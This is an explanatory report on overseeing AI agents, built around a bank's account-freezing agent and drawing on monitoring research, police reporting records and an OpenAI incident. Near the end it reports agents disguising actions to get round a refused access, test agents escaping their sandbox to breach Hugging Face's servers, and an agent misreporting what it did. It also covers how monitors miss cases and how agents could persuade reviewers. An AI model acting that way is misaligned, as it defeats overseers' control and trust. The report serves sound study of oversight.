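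They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures for full reasoning support a milder conclusion. Full reasoning raised accuracy by about seven points, as much as two-sided arguments did, but only because people accepted more correct answers. That gain helps the baker little, since the baker needs a reviewer to reject a wrong decision. One-sided arguments did worst on that measure and two-sided arguments did best. However, each rejection rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so gaps of five or six points could easily be chance.

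Reviewers may also prefer explanations that don't help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some of it. Participants preferred reasoning that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text and raised more false alarms on correct reasoning in the formats they preferred. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tried flowcharts, citations and summaries of the task's requirements to help people follow an agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that, in those studies, an interface designed for finding errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. A bank should therefore test its review screen by planting wrongful freezes rather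 than by asking reviewers which screen they prefer.

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the problem alone. The baker's record met that condition because the agent cited two reports that the supervisor could open. A reason such as "unusual pattern of activity" would have given her nothing to open. The same source notes that people over-rely less on AI if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The bank could show its reviewers the alert, the deposits and the fraud reports, and ask for a provisional verdict before displaying the agent's reason. This would take longer, but it should particularly help when the reason is fluent but wrong.

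The platform's log should be on the same screen as the agent's justification, because reviewers may otherwise rely on what the agent wrote. Most participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) relied mainly on the agent's reasoning. One agent in the study wrote that it had added a large latte to the cart when it had added a medium one.

Even well-designed help may not be enough when the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging a system they knew was usually correct, and found it difficult to help them. A supervisor at the bank is in a similar position, because most of the freezes she reads are justified.

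### Finding the decisive error in a long transcript

A reviewer who knows that a run failed still has to find where it went wrong. The baker lost access to her money at 16:12, but the mistake came earlier, when the agent accepted two reports about someone else as being about the sender. Researchers call this task "failure attribution". They give a model the transcript of a failed run and ask it to find the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest one whose correction would have let the run succeed.

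In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, made the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking one film, and reported five films instead of six at step 19. In their method, a model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces how each error spread before choosing the decisive one.

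They tested it on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, and on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, whose makers replayed successful runs and inserted an error partway through. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 much longer runs that had failed without interference. The table gives the share of runs in which a model named exactly the right step:

| Benchmark | Origin of the errors | Average steps per run | One prompt | Best method tested |
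|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Arose naturally | 22 | 15–18% | 53% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted by researchers | 7.5 in the full collection | 68–72% | 80% |
| LongRCA Bench | Arose naturally | 156 | 8% | 24% |

The LongRCA scores come from a fairly small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a subset of 200 runs, OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol reached 17% with one prompt and 30% with the best method, so a better model helps but still misses most of the errors. Near misses are common, at least in the short runs of Who&When, where a single prompt led to the right step or a neighbouring one about 46% of the time. That may be close enough for a human auditor.

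Some of the difficulty comes from the question itself. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in only 40% of cases, and in 38% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and dropped the unclear runs before anyone scored the models. The bank should expect similar disputes between its supervisors and auditors, even when both have the full record.

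High scores on inserted errors may be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. In the 311 runs they examined from one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found every error, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 59%. The errors evidently differed from the surrounding text in ways unrelated to being wrong. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the same runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. A bank that trained an AI auditor on artificial mistakes could end up with one that misses real mistakes.

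These scores also apply only when somebody has already noticed the failure. The command to freeze the baker's account ran successfully and followed a policy, so nothing in the transcript marked it as a failure. An AI auditor would first have had to suspect that the freeze was wrong, and to do that it needs the tests that separate wrongful actions from justified ones.

### When the reviewer resembles the agent

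An AI reviewer may be lenient towards a model like itself. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, and that the better a model recognised its own writing, the more it favoured it. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Both groups studied the grading of answers by models that are now old, so their results don't show how often a reviewer would excuse a similar model's harmful action.

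Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If the agent mistakes two people with similar names for the same person, a reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake, however strictly it judges.

Anthropic's AI reviewer checks Claude agents, and it ran on a Claude model itself when the company first described it. The experiment with 1,053 testers cannot show whether a reviewer misses more when the agent runs on a related model, because the dangerous command replaced whatever the agent had proposed. A bank could find out by running agents from two suppliers and having reviewers from both suppliers read the same wrongful freezes. Suppose supplier A's reviewer misses 20% of the wrongful freezes by A's agent and 10% of those by B's. A's freezes may just be harder to judge. But if B's reviewer misses 10% of A's and 20% of B's, each reviewer is doing worse on its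 own supplier's agent, and the bank should use each to check the other supplier's agent.

### Whether the reviewer should see the agent's reasons

Designers disagree about what an AI reviewer should see. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the software removes all of the agent's prose and its tools' output. OpenAI's internal monitor reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

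Anthropic removes the agent's messages mainly because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Removing tool results protects the reviewer from instructions that an attacker may have hidden in a web page or file the agent reads. In the company's tests, the reviewer did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

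The final design missed 17% of the 52 actions in the set, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The design has two stages. The first is a quick check, tuned to block when in doubt, which missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the second, the model reasons about each flagged action before deciding, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. Apparently, a reviewer can still reason its way to a wrong approval without seeing the agent's arguments.

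The case for showing reviewers an agent's reasoning is that some mistakes are very hard to find without it. Xu and Gao asked three models to find inserted errors with and without the agent's reasoning. The models found 56% to 59% of the errors with it and 11% to 15% without it, a drop of 42 to 46 points. However, the errors were inserted by giving the agent a misleading instruction, so the mistake often appeared in the reasoning itself. The agents also weren't trying to persuade anyone. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments on cheating models, a monitor also caught much more cheating when it could read the reasoning.

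The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's reviewer has to decide within moments whether the user authorised an action, and the user's words are the best evidence of that. Xu and Gao's models had to find a mistake in a finished run, as an auditor would. Anthropic accepts that the approaches complement each other, because reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless, but it can also look innocent when the action that follows is harmful.

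For the bank, hiding tool results from the reviewer would be a worse mistake than hiding the agent's reasons. Only the fraud reports, which the agent had opened with a tool, indicated that the baker's freeze was wrong. A reviewer that saw only the alert and the freeze command couldn't have noticed the different name. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own reviewer. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The company has since given its reviewer more facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. These facts come from the system itself, so they are safer to rely on than the agent's description.

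A bank could also use two AI reviewers, one that reads only the facts and one that also reads the agent's reason, and send a case to a person if either flags it. The second reviewer could then flag a freeze because of the agent's reason, but couldn't use that reason to overrule a flag from the first. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 2% of justified freezes and their false alarms didn't overlap, people would have to read about 200 justified freezes a day, instead of 100 with one reviewer.

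### An experiment that could decide it

Nobody seems to have varied the two things separately, the agent's reasons and the tool results, on the same set of realistic actions. To do so, researchers would first collect recorded runs, both justified and wrongful, and have people establish the right verdict from evidence outside the transcript. The same AI reviewer would then read every run in four versions:

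| | Tool results hidden | Tool results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons hidden | Request and commands | Request, commands and documents |
| Reasons shown | Request, commands and reasons | Everything |

The researchers would adjust the reviewer so that it blocked the same share of justified actions in each version, say 1%, and could then compare the share of wrongful actions it missed. Without this adjustment, the reviewer would seem best at spotting wrongful actions in whichever version it blocked most readily.

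The wrongful runs should include honest mistakes like the baker's, actions that exceeded the agent's authority, and runs in which the researchers had told the agent to do something forbidden and persuade the reviewer to approve it. If reasons help reviewers catch honest mistakes but make them miss more wrongful actions when the agent argues its case, each camp is right about the danger it has in mind, and the bank needs the arrangement with two reviewers. If reasons help even when the agent argues its case, Anthropic's objection is much weaker.

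Fifty-two wrongful actions would be too few. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 17% miss rate from a 10% one, the researchers would need about 370 wrongful runs of each type for each version. With four versions, they would need nearly 1,500 of each type if every version covered different runs, and fewer if all versions covered the same ones.

The researchers should repeat the test with fraud staff. Some would decide whether to approve freezes while customers waited, and others would review the records afterwards, with ten minutes for each. This would replace the bank's assumed 60% with a measured figure for its own reviewers, and show how much of the testers' poor performance came from having to decide in the middle of other work.

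A single round would not show how agents adapt. If developers train an agent on the reviewer's decisions, it may learn to write whatever gets a freeze approved. The researchers would have to train a copy of the agent against each version and run the comparison again. If, after that training, the reviewer misses more wrongful freezes when it sees the agent's reasons than when it doesn't, the bank should stop accepting those reasons as grounds for approving a freeze.

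## What happened where organisations wrote up every intervention

For years, some organisations have required a written account of every drastic step. Researchers can study the results without running an experiment, but the requirement was not assigned at random, and most of the organisations changed other things at the same time. The police records come first because they are the closest match to a bank's written accounts of every freeze.

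### A report for every pointed gun

According to *Progress toward national estimates of police use of force*, 96.4% of US police agencies in a 2013 government survey required a report when an officer fired a gun. Only about 46% required one when an officer drew a gun and didn't fire. Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, used that difference to ask whether requiring the extra report is associated with fewer deaths.

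The researchers calculated a death rate for each of more than 1,100 city and county departments, using 5,141 fatal police shootings between 2000 and 2015 from Fatal Encounters, a database that volunteers compile and paid researchers check. They then compared the rates with census data and with the policies departments had reported in the survey. Departments that required a report whenever an officer pointed a gun had significantly lower death rates. No other policy they tested made a significant difference, and the requirement was not associated with more deaths among officers.

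In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Jennings and Rubado estimated that at least 40 fewer people would have died over the 16 years if the ten departments with the highest death rates had required these reports. That is one death per department every four years, which would be a large effect for a form that takes a few minutes, provided the reports caused the difference.

Jennings and Rubado say that the association doesn't demonstrate cause, and their interviews suggest that the departments keenest on good practice adopt the rule. Such departments may also train officers better and dismiss dangerous ones sooner. Deaths also depend on things a police chief doesn't control. *On the challenges associated with the study of police* cites research by Daniel Nagin that links fatal police shootings to how many people in a state own guns, and lower death rates to better access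 to trauma centres. A department near a good hospital could therefore have fewer deaths from the same number of shootings.

A further weakness is that Jennings and Rubado knew each department's policy only as of 2013 but counted deaths from 2000. A department such as Norwich, Connecticut, which added the rule around 2009, counts as having had it all along. This kind of error usually hides a real effect, but it could create a false one if the departments that later adopted the rule already had few shootings.

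A simpler comparison strengthens the worry about good departments. In *Examining the Role of Use of Force Policies in Ending Police Violence*, Sinyangwe (2016) looked at 91 of the largest US police departments. Those that required reports of both force and threats of force killed 25% fewer people per head of population. But all eight restrictions he examined were associated with fewer killings, including a rule about verbal warnings that most of the departments already had. His regression tested the number of restrictions a department had, so it can't isolate the effect of the reports. Sinyangwe, who campaigns for police reform, himself asks whether the policies or the culture of the departments that adopt them explain the result.

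In *Evidence on Measures to Reduce Excessive Use of Force by the Police*, Bechtel, Ostfeld and Shaefer (2023) reviewed both studies and concluded that neither establishes causation. They give more weight to comparisons of the same place before and after a change, because the department's character is then less likely to explain the difference.

### Dallas before and after

On 1 January 2013, Dallas police began requiring officers to file a report each time they pointed a gun. *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document* (Shjarback, 2021) examined what followed. The researchers summarised the results in a newspaper article, which is quoted in *Why txlege should add point and report* (Grits for Breakfast, 2021). Dallas officers shot at people an average of 15.3 times a year in the ten years before the rule and 13.0 times a year in the six years after it, a fall of 15%.

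That fall is fairly weak evidence by itself. If shootings occur independently of each other, a gap at least this large between the two averages would occur about a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. The researchers' statistical model found a significant, gradual decline, but it began in late 2015, nearly three years after the rule. If the rule worked by making officers hesitate before raising a gun, it should have had an effect sooner, unless supervisors took years to enforce it.

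Before the rule, officers had mistaken something harmless, such as a phone, for a gun in 18% of the shootings that involved a real or supposed gun. Afterwards the share was 4%. There were about 78 shootings in the later period, so 4% means three people at most, but this fall is harder to attribute to chance than the fall in total shootings. It also fits the idea that officers who point their guns less often have more time to see what a person is holding, though the researchers say they can only speculate about the mechanism. Nobody can check whether Dallas officers pointed their guns less often than before, because the department didn't require reports of it until 2013.

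Other changes in Dallas could explain the decline. Police Magazine's *Dallas Police Excessive-Force Complaints Drop Dramatically* (2015) reports that complaints of excessive force fell from 147 in 2009 to 13 by mid-November 2015, and that the police chief, David Brown, credited a shift towards de-escalation. *The Danger Imperative* (Reshanov, 2022) recounts that a gunman ambushed Dallas officers in July 2016 and killed five of them. The attack could have made officers quicker to shoot, or less willing to stop people. A comparison with similar cities that had no such rule would have helped to separate these explanations, but the published figures don't include one.

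The reports are useful even if they didn't change anybody's behaviour. *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, by Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues, compared 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 occasions when officers drew their guns but didn't fire. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. Records of shootings alone can't support that analysis. Similarly, to learn what leads its agent to freeze an account, the bank needs records of the accounts the agent looked at and left alone, as well as those it froze.

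### Five referrals in 1,230 reports

Seattle's police wrote reports on their use of force and had a chain of supervisors to read them. The Justice Department's *Investigation of the Seattle Police Department* (2011) examined about 1,230 of these reports, from January 2009 to April 2011, and found that supervisors at all levels had referred five of them for further review.

The investigators' policing experts then read a random sample of the same reports. They judged that officers had used unnecessary or excessive force in nearly 20% of the cases, and in 57% of those involving batons. The police department had sent none of the cases the experts judged excessive to its internal affairs office. The investigators found no first-line supervisor who had been held to account for conducting a poor review.

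If the 20% held across all the reports, about 246 of them described excessive force. Even if all five referrals were among those 246, supervisors referred only 2% of them. They may have noticed more problems than they referred. In one case, an officer used a baton to pry open a man's mouth and retrieve drugs. His supervisor recognised this as a misuse of the baton, but nobody in the chain of command treated it as unreasonable force. A supervisor who only talks to the officer corrects one person and leaves an investigator with nothing to compare with other cases.

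The reports were often poor. Officers relied on stock phrases such as "took a fighting stance", and described throwing someone down as guiding or escorting them to the ground. In at least 17 instances, an officer's use of force appeared in a colleague's statement but not in the summary, so the department did not count it. Although Seattle required officers to write up every use of force, half of the internal investigations into complaints about force had no matching force report.

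### The dispute over the 20%

City officials doubted the figure and asked which cases it came from. GBH's *Faith in Seattle police shaken by DOJ investigation* (2012) reports that the federal government was still refusing to say three months later. Matthew Hickman, a Seattle University criminologist and former Justice Department statistician, obtained the reports from the police and began his own count.

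Hickman set out his objections in Crosscut's *City of Seattle should brush aside feds' police lawsuit threat* (2012). One concerns the sample. The investigators read half of all the baton cases, a disproportionately large share, because batons were of special interest. This is a normal way to sample if the final estimate weights each type of case by its share of all reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,230 reports involve batons and 57% of those are excessive, against 15% of the rest. An analyst who reads 50 baton cases and 150 others and pools them without weighting gets 25.5%. The correctly weighted figure is 18.4%. Hickman thought it very likely that the investigators had not weighted their estimate, but he inferred this from the fact that they didn't mention doing so. He also estimated a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, and thought that an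 excessive-force rate of 2% would be more in line with research on other cities.

The US Attorney in Seattle, Jenny Durkan, replied that the statistics were reliable, but that anyone arguing over 20%, 10% or 5% was missing the question. She said the city should look at the examples.

Hickman disputed the examples too. The investigators described four officers who punched and kneed a small man and struck him with a flashlight after finding him drunk and asleep in bed. Hickman pointed out that they had left out the bleeding victim at the scene and the witnesses who said that the attacker was violent and still in the house. In another case, the investigators criticised officers for not calling in a colleague trained in dealing with mental illness. According to Hickman, the report shows that one was there. Anyone with the file can check whether the trained colleague was present, but a more detailed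 report would probably not have settled the first dispute, which is about how much force a given danger justifies.

He and Loren Atherley later published a recount of 1,240 incidents, which Q13 Fox's *Private study* summarises. They found about 2.4 uses of force per 100 arrests and one potentially excessive use per 1,180 arrests. The Q13 article mistakenly compares the 2.4 with the government's 20%, which is a share of uses of force, not of arrests. At the recount's rates, 1,180 arrests would involve about 28 uses of force, one of them potentially excessive, so the figure comparable to the government's 20% is roughly 3.5%.

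The methods differ in what they count as excessive. The investigators' experts applied a legal standard to the whole situation. Hickman's preferred methods compare the level of force with the level of resistance, which is more consistent but depends heavily on how the officer described the resistance. If officers write "fighting stance" by habit, the method will rate force as acceptable that a witness might call excessive. Hickman and Atherley caution that it may be impossible to identify excessive force from such records.

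For judging the supervisors, the dispute matters less than it seems:

| Share of force that was excessive | Whose estimate | Problem cases in 1,230 reports | Most that five referrals could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Justice Department | 246 | 2% |
| 3.5% | Hickman and Atherley's recount | 43 | 12% |
| 2% | Hickman, from research on other cities | 25 | 20% |

Even on the estimate most favourable to the police, supervisors failed to refer at least four in five problem cases. That is far worse than the 60% assumed for the bank's reviewers.

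### What a low error rate can mean

Seattle agreed in 2012 to reform its police under a federal monitor, then rewrote its rules on force and set up a much more thorough review. The Seattle Police Department (2020) stated that it investigated and reviewed each use of force separately, and that in 2019 officers used the most serious levels of force 20 times in more than 850,000 dispatches. In one later set of 2,252 cases, reviewers found that 12 (0.5%) violated policy.

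That could mean that officers had become very careful, or that reviewers were missing most of the wrongful force. A low percentage proves little by itself. The supervisors whose work the Justice Department condemned had referred 0.4% of their cases, although referring a case isn't the same as finding a violation, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The share of cases that reviewers find to be wrongful is the true share multiplied by their detection rate. They would find about 12 cases in 2,252 if 0.6% of the force was wrongful and they caught nearly 90% of it, or if 20% was wrongful and they caught less than 3% of it.

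To tell these apart, someone outside the chain of command has to reread the cases, as the federal monitor did in Seattle. According to The Columbian's *Seattle police killings rose under federal oversight according to data analysis*, he found that the vast majority of the force he assessed complied with the settlement. This makes the favourable reading of the 0.5% more plausible. The article is mainly about an independent analysis that found killings by Seattle police had risen under oversight. The monitor replied that such a count can't show whether the shootings were justified. He was right, and a falling count can't show whether force was justified either. The Columbian's *Seattle police use of force nears all time lows* reports that the city's inspector general found force less frequent in 2021 to 2023 than in any year since 2015. Fewer arrests, fewer officers or better judgement could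 each explain that.

Outside complaints are another way to check reviewers' judgments. The Seattle Office of Inspector General has analysed claims and lawsuits against the police between 2014 and 2023, including those over excessive force. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure, because many people with good cases never sue and some of the cases brought are weak. Still, if the city often paid compensation over force that its reviewers had approved, it would have reason to doubt the reviewers. The bank could likewise check what its reviewers had said about every freeze that an ombudsman or court later reversed.

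### The 2020 protests

The new system worked when the number of cases was that of an ordinary year. During the 2020 protests, officers used force so often that Seattle could not complete its reviews on time. The department told supervisors to screen the cases for problematic force and refer any they found.

This triage was a sensible emergency measure in one respect, because it got the worst cases to an investigator sooner than a queue would have. But the supervisors' screening replaced a full reading of each case, and the department lost several things as a result.

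Under full review, someone else reads even the cases that a supervisor considers harmless. Screening removed this second opinion, because a case went no further once the supervisor had passed it. Seattle's supervisors had failed at that stage a decade earlier. A supervisor at a protest may also have given the order to clear the street, and would then be screening the results of his own decision.

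It also lost the means to compare 2020 with other years. Reviewers who judge every case know what share of all cases they reject, but if supervisors pass on only the cases that trouble them, a fall in the share rejected could reflect better conduct or more tolerant supervisors. Patterns also became harder to see. A supervisor who reads a single report of an officer using pepper spray may find it reasonable, while 50 such reports from the same hour could show that the tactic itself was wrong. A review of 28 months of Seattle's force reports, summarised by the Associated Press (2017), found patterns of this kind. Black residents made up 8% of the population and about a third of the people subjected to force, though the force used on them was no more severe.

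Seattle could have kept some of this with little extra work by having people outside the chain of command read a random sample of the cases that supervisors had passed. The bank should prepare for the same situation because a wave of fraud would raise the number of freezes just when its fraud staff are busiest. It would be better to decide in advance which reviews can wait and how large a sample to keep reviewing than to leave those decisions to whoever is on duty.

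### Reasons by the hundred million

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires written reasons on a far larger scale than any police force does. A platform must send the user a statement of reasons whenever it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts and the rule the platform relied on, mention any use of automation and explain how to contest the decision. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

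Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million statements in the first 100 days from the eight largest social media platforms alone, or 3.5 million a day. At the bank's rate of ten minutes per record, it would take about 98,000 people to keep up with reading them. By 2025 the total from all platforms had passed ten billion.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from the first two months and found that platforms used automation to detect and decide most cases. X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. TikTok made more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. The gap may partly reflect stricter rules or worse content on TikTok, and partly how each company counts decisions and how fully it reports them, but the database can't show how much each factor contributes.

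An outside reader can learn little about any one case from the entries. One of the most common grounds in those two months was that the content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, which could cover almost anything. The database doesn't contain the post, so nobody can compare the reason with what the user wrote. In the baker's case, the equivalent would be publishing "sender appears in fraud reports" but withholding the reports. Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and found some gain in transparency, but concluded that the database leaves platforms a great deal of discretion over what they disclose.

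The database has been more useful for checking companies than for checking individual decisions. Trujillo and his co-authors compared it with the reports that platforms publish about their own moderation, and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's the most inconsistent. They could do this only because every platform has to fill in the same fields. If a bank regulator collected freeze records in a common format, it could similarly use the counts, without reading the written reasons, to spot a bank whose agent freezes ten times as many accounts as its rivals' agents do.

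The user who receives the statement, however, knows what the post said and can tell when the reason is wrong. None of the three studies measured whether users noticed wrong reasons, or whether having to state a reason led platforms to make fewer mistakes.

### The FBI's searches

The FBI's searches of surveillance data are a better test of whether written reasons can work at high volume. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. An FBI employee may search these messages for an American's name only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

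Employees broke this rule on a large scale. A court opinion released in 2023 described searches for people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, for protesters arrested in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its system so that employees had to choose to include Section 702 data, which the software had previously searched by default. They also had to write a justification specific to the case before reading the results of a search for an American, and a lawyer had to approve large batches of searches.

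The FBI's internal auditors compared samples of searches from before and after the first changes. Compliance with the rules rose from 82% in the year to March 2021 to 96% between July 2021 and March 2022. The written justification is only one of several possible causes of this large improvement. The new default alone would have removed many careless searches, and employees also had new training and knew that Congress was about to decide whether to renew the law. The auditors were not independent of the FBI, and because they judge a search partly by its recorded basis, employees who learned to write better justifications could have raised the compliance rate without searching any differently.

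The number of searches fell even more than the error rate. The FBI ran about 3 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021 and about 119,000 in the following year. Much of the earlier figure came from one investigation into foreign hackers, in which the bureau searched for nearly 2 million potential victims. Still, a 96% fall in searches would have prevented most of the improper ones even if nobody's judgement had improved. In the antibiotic trial, the prompt also worked by making doctors drop the order. This suggests that, before hiring people to review the freezes, the bank should ask whether its agent needs to freeze 5,000 accounts a day.

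In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and Justice Department lawyers to audit the searches afterwards. That year the department discovered that a filter in one FBI system let employees narrow their results to a particular person's messages without the system logging this as a search. Because these searches were not logged, they went through no justification, approval or audit. Actions taken by a script that bypasses the bank's platform would go unlogged and unreviewed in the same way.

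### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a system at Cigna, a large US health insurer, in which doctors signed rejections without reviewing the claims. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or treatment justified. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could reject it as medically unnecessary. According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors could sign 50 rejections at a time without opening a patient's file.

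At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. At the same 1.2 seconds, one person could sign all of the bank's 5,000 daily freezes in an hour and 40 minutes, and every record would name a real person as approver.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, that it used simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. The last point is fair, but a patient whose insurer won't pay may get the bill, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

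The 1.2 seconds would be less troubling if doctors had carefully examined the list of diagnoses. Checking each claim against it would then need no medical judgement, and a batch signature would be reasonable. The bank could approve a rule for freezing accounts the same way. But the record should then show that a doctor approved the rule, on what date and on what evidence, and that software applied it to the patient, because patients would take a doctor's signature on each rejection to mean that someone had considered their case.

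Cigna's own documents contained the average review time that exposed the practice. A bank can easily record when a reviewer opens a case, which documents she opens and when she decides. If she upholds a freeze without opening the fraud reports, the log will show it, whatever reasons she writes. Reviewers who know this may leave files open to make their reviews look longer, so the bank would still need to test them by planting wrongful freezes among their cases.

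## What AI companies' monitoring and incident inquiries show

At Cigna, software sorted the claims and people signed the ones it passed to them. AI companies now use models to sort their agents' work, and people read only the cases the models flag. Figures from this monitoring come from real use, so they are closer to the bank's situation than most experiments are. But the companies decide what to count and run most of the tests themselves.

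### A model that reads OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some internal systems and read the code of the safeguards meant to restrain them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews sessions after they end, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity level, and it sends suspicious sessions to people. It covers all but 0.1% of the traffic, missing mainly unusual or local set-ups. The review happens after the agent has acted, although OpenAI says faster checks might eventually happen beforehand.

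Over five months the monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. If the total was 20 million, the monitor raised one alert per 20,000 transcripts, or about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one.

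In one session, an agent was refused access and tried several ways around the refusal, including disguising what it was doing, before it settled on a permitted method. Staff found that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged this. They rewrote the instructions, and similar cases became rarer but did not stop. A single alert had led to a change that affected every later session. Changes like this are the main benefit the bank could expect from reviewing freezes afterward.

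### Why matching employees' reports proves little

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and found others that they hadn't. Its detection rate for all misbehaviour could still be below 100%, because employees mostly notice and report obvious cases, which a monitor probably also catches easily.

Suppose that 1,000 sessions went wrong, 100 obviously and 900 subtly. The monitor catches all of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, for a total of 190. Employees report 20 sessions, all obvious, so the monitor has caught every session they reported but missed 810 of the 1,000. An analyst who assumed that the monitor and the employees find cases independently would conclude from the complete overlap that only 190 sessions went wrong.

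The usual remedy is to have people read a random sample of what the monitor passed. This works for the bank, where one freeze in 500 is wrongful, but not for misbehaviour this rare. If one in every 20,000 sessions the monitor passes is bad, reviewers need to read about 60,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. OpenAI has admitted that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK.

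The remaining option is to test the monitor on planted cases. OpenAI tested its monitor with an agent that tries to sabotage code changes, and the monitor caught every attempt. The company acknowledges that this test is easier than real use in several ways. Planted cases also have to resemble the misbehaviour that the monitor would miss, and nobody knows exactly what that looks like.

### Alerts that did not stop the run

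In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

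The monitors described in March weren't running on these tests. The 99.9% figure referred to internal coding work, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the tests to measure what the models could do. A bank could make the same mistake by monitoring every freeze in its live system while engineers test a new version of the agent elsewhere with a working login.

People at OpenAI did receive warnings from other sources. OpenAI lists them in its technical report on the incident:

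| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
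| 5 July | An alert after an outage; responders found that someone had gained administrator access to a package server | They took the server offline and revoked credentials; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | They stopped the tests and on 20 July made the connection to Hugging Face |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, after the first three warnings. The responders had the essential facts on 27 June, when they knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating. A better detector would have given them another alert, which they would have judged the same way. The failure was in referral, much as it was in Seattle, where a supervisor recognised the misuse of a baton but nobody sent the case further.

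OpenAI could also have predicted which runs needed watching. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part in the discussion. OpenAI could have used existing technology to prioritize runs for monitoring based on unsolved tasks and run length.

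### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. The company is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The most important change may be that responders are now expected to pause the activity when a very severe alert arrives, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule makes sense for a test, because pausing one wastes little beyond time and computing. The bank would find it harder to apply, since other customers could lose their savings if it suspended the agent during a wave of fraud.

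By October the monitoring had four layers, which Diario TI's *OpenAI* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe:

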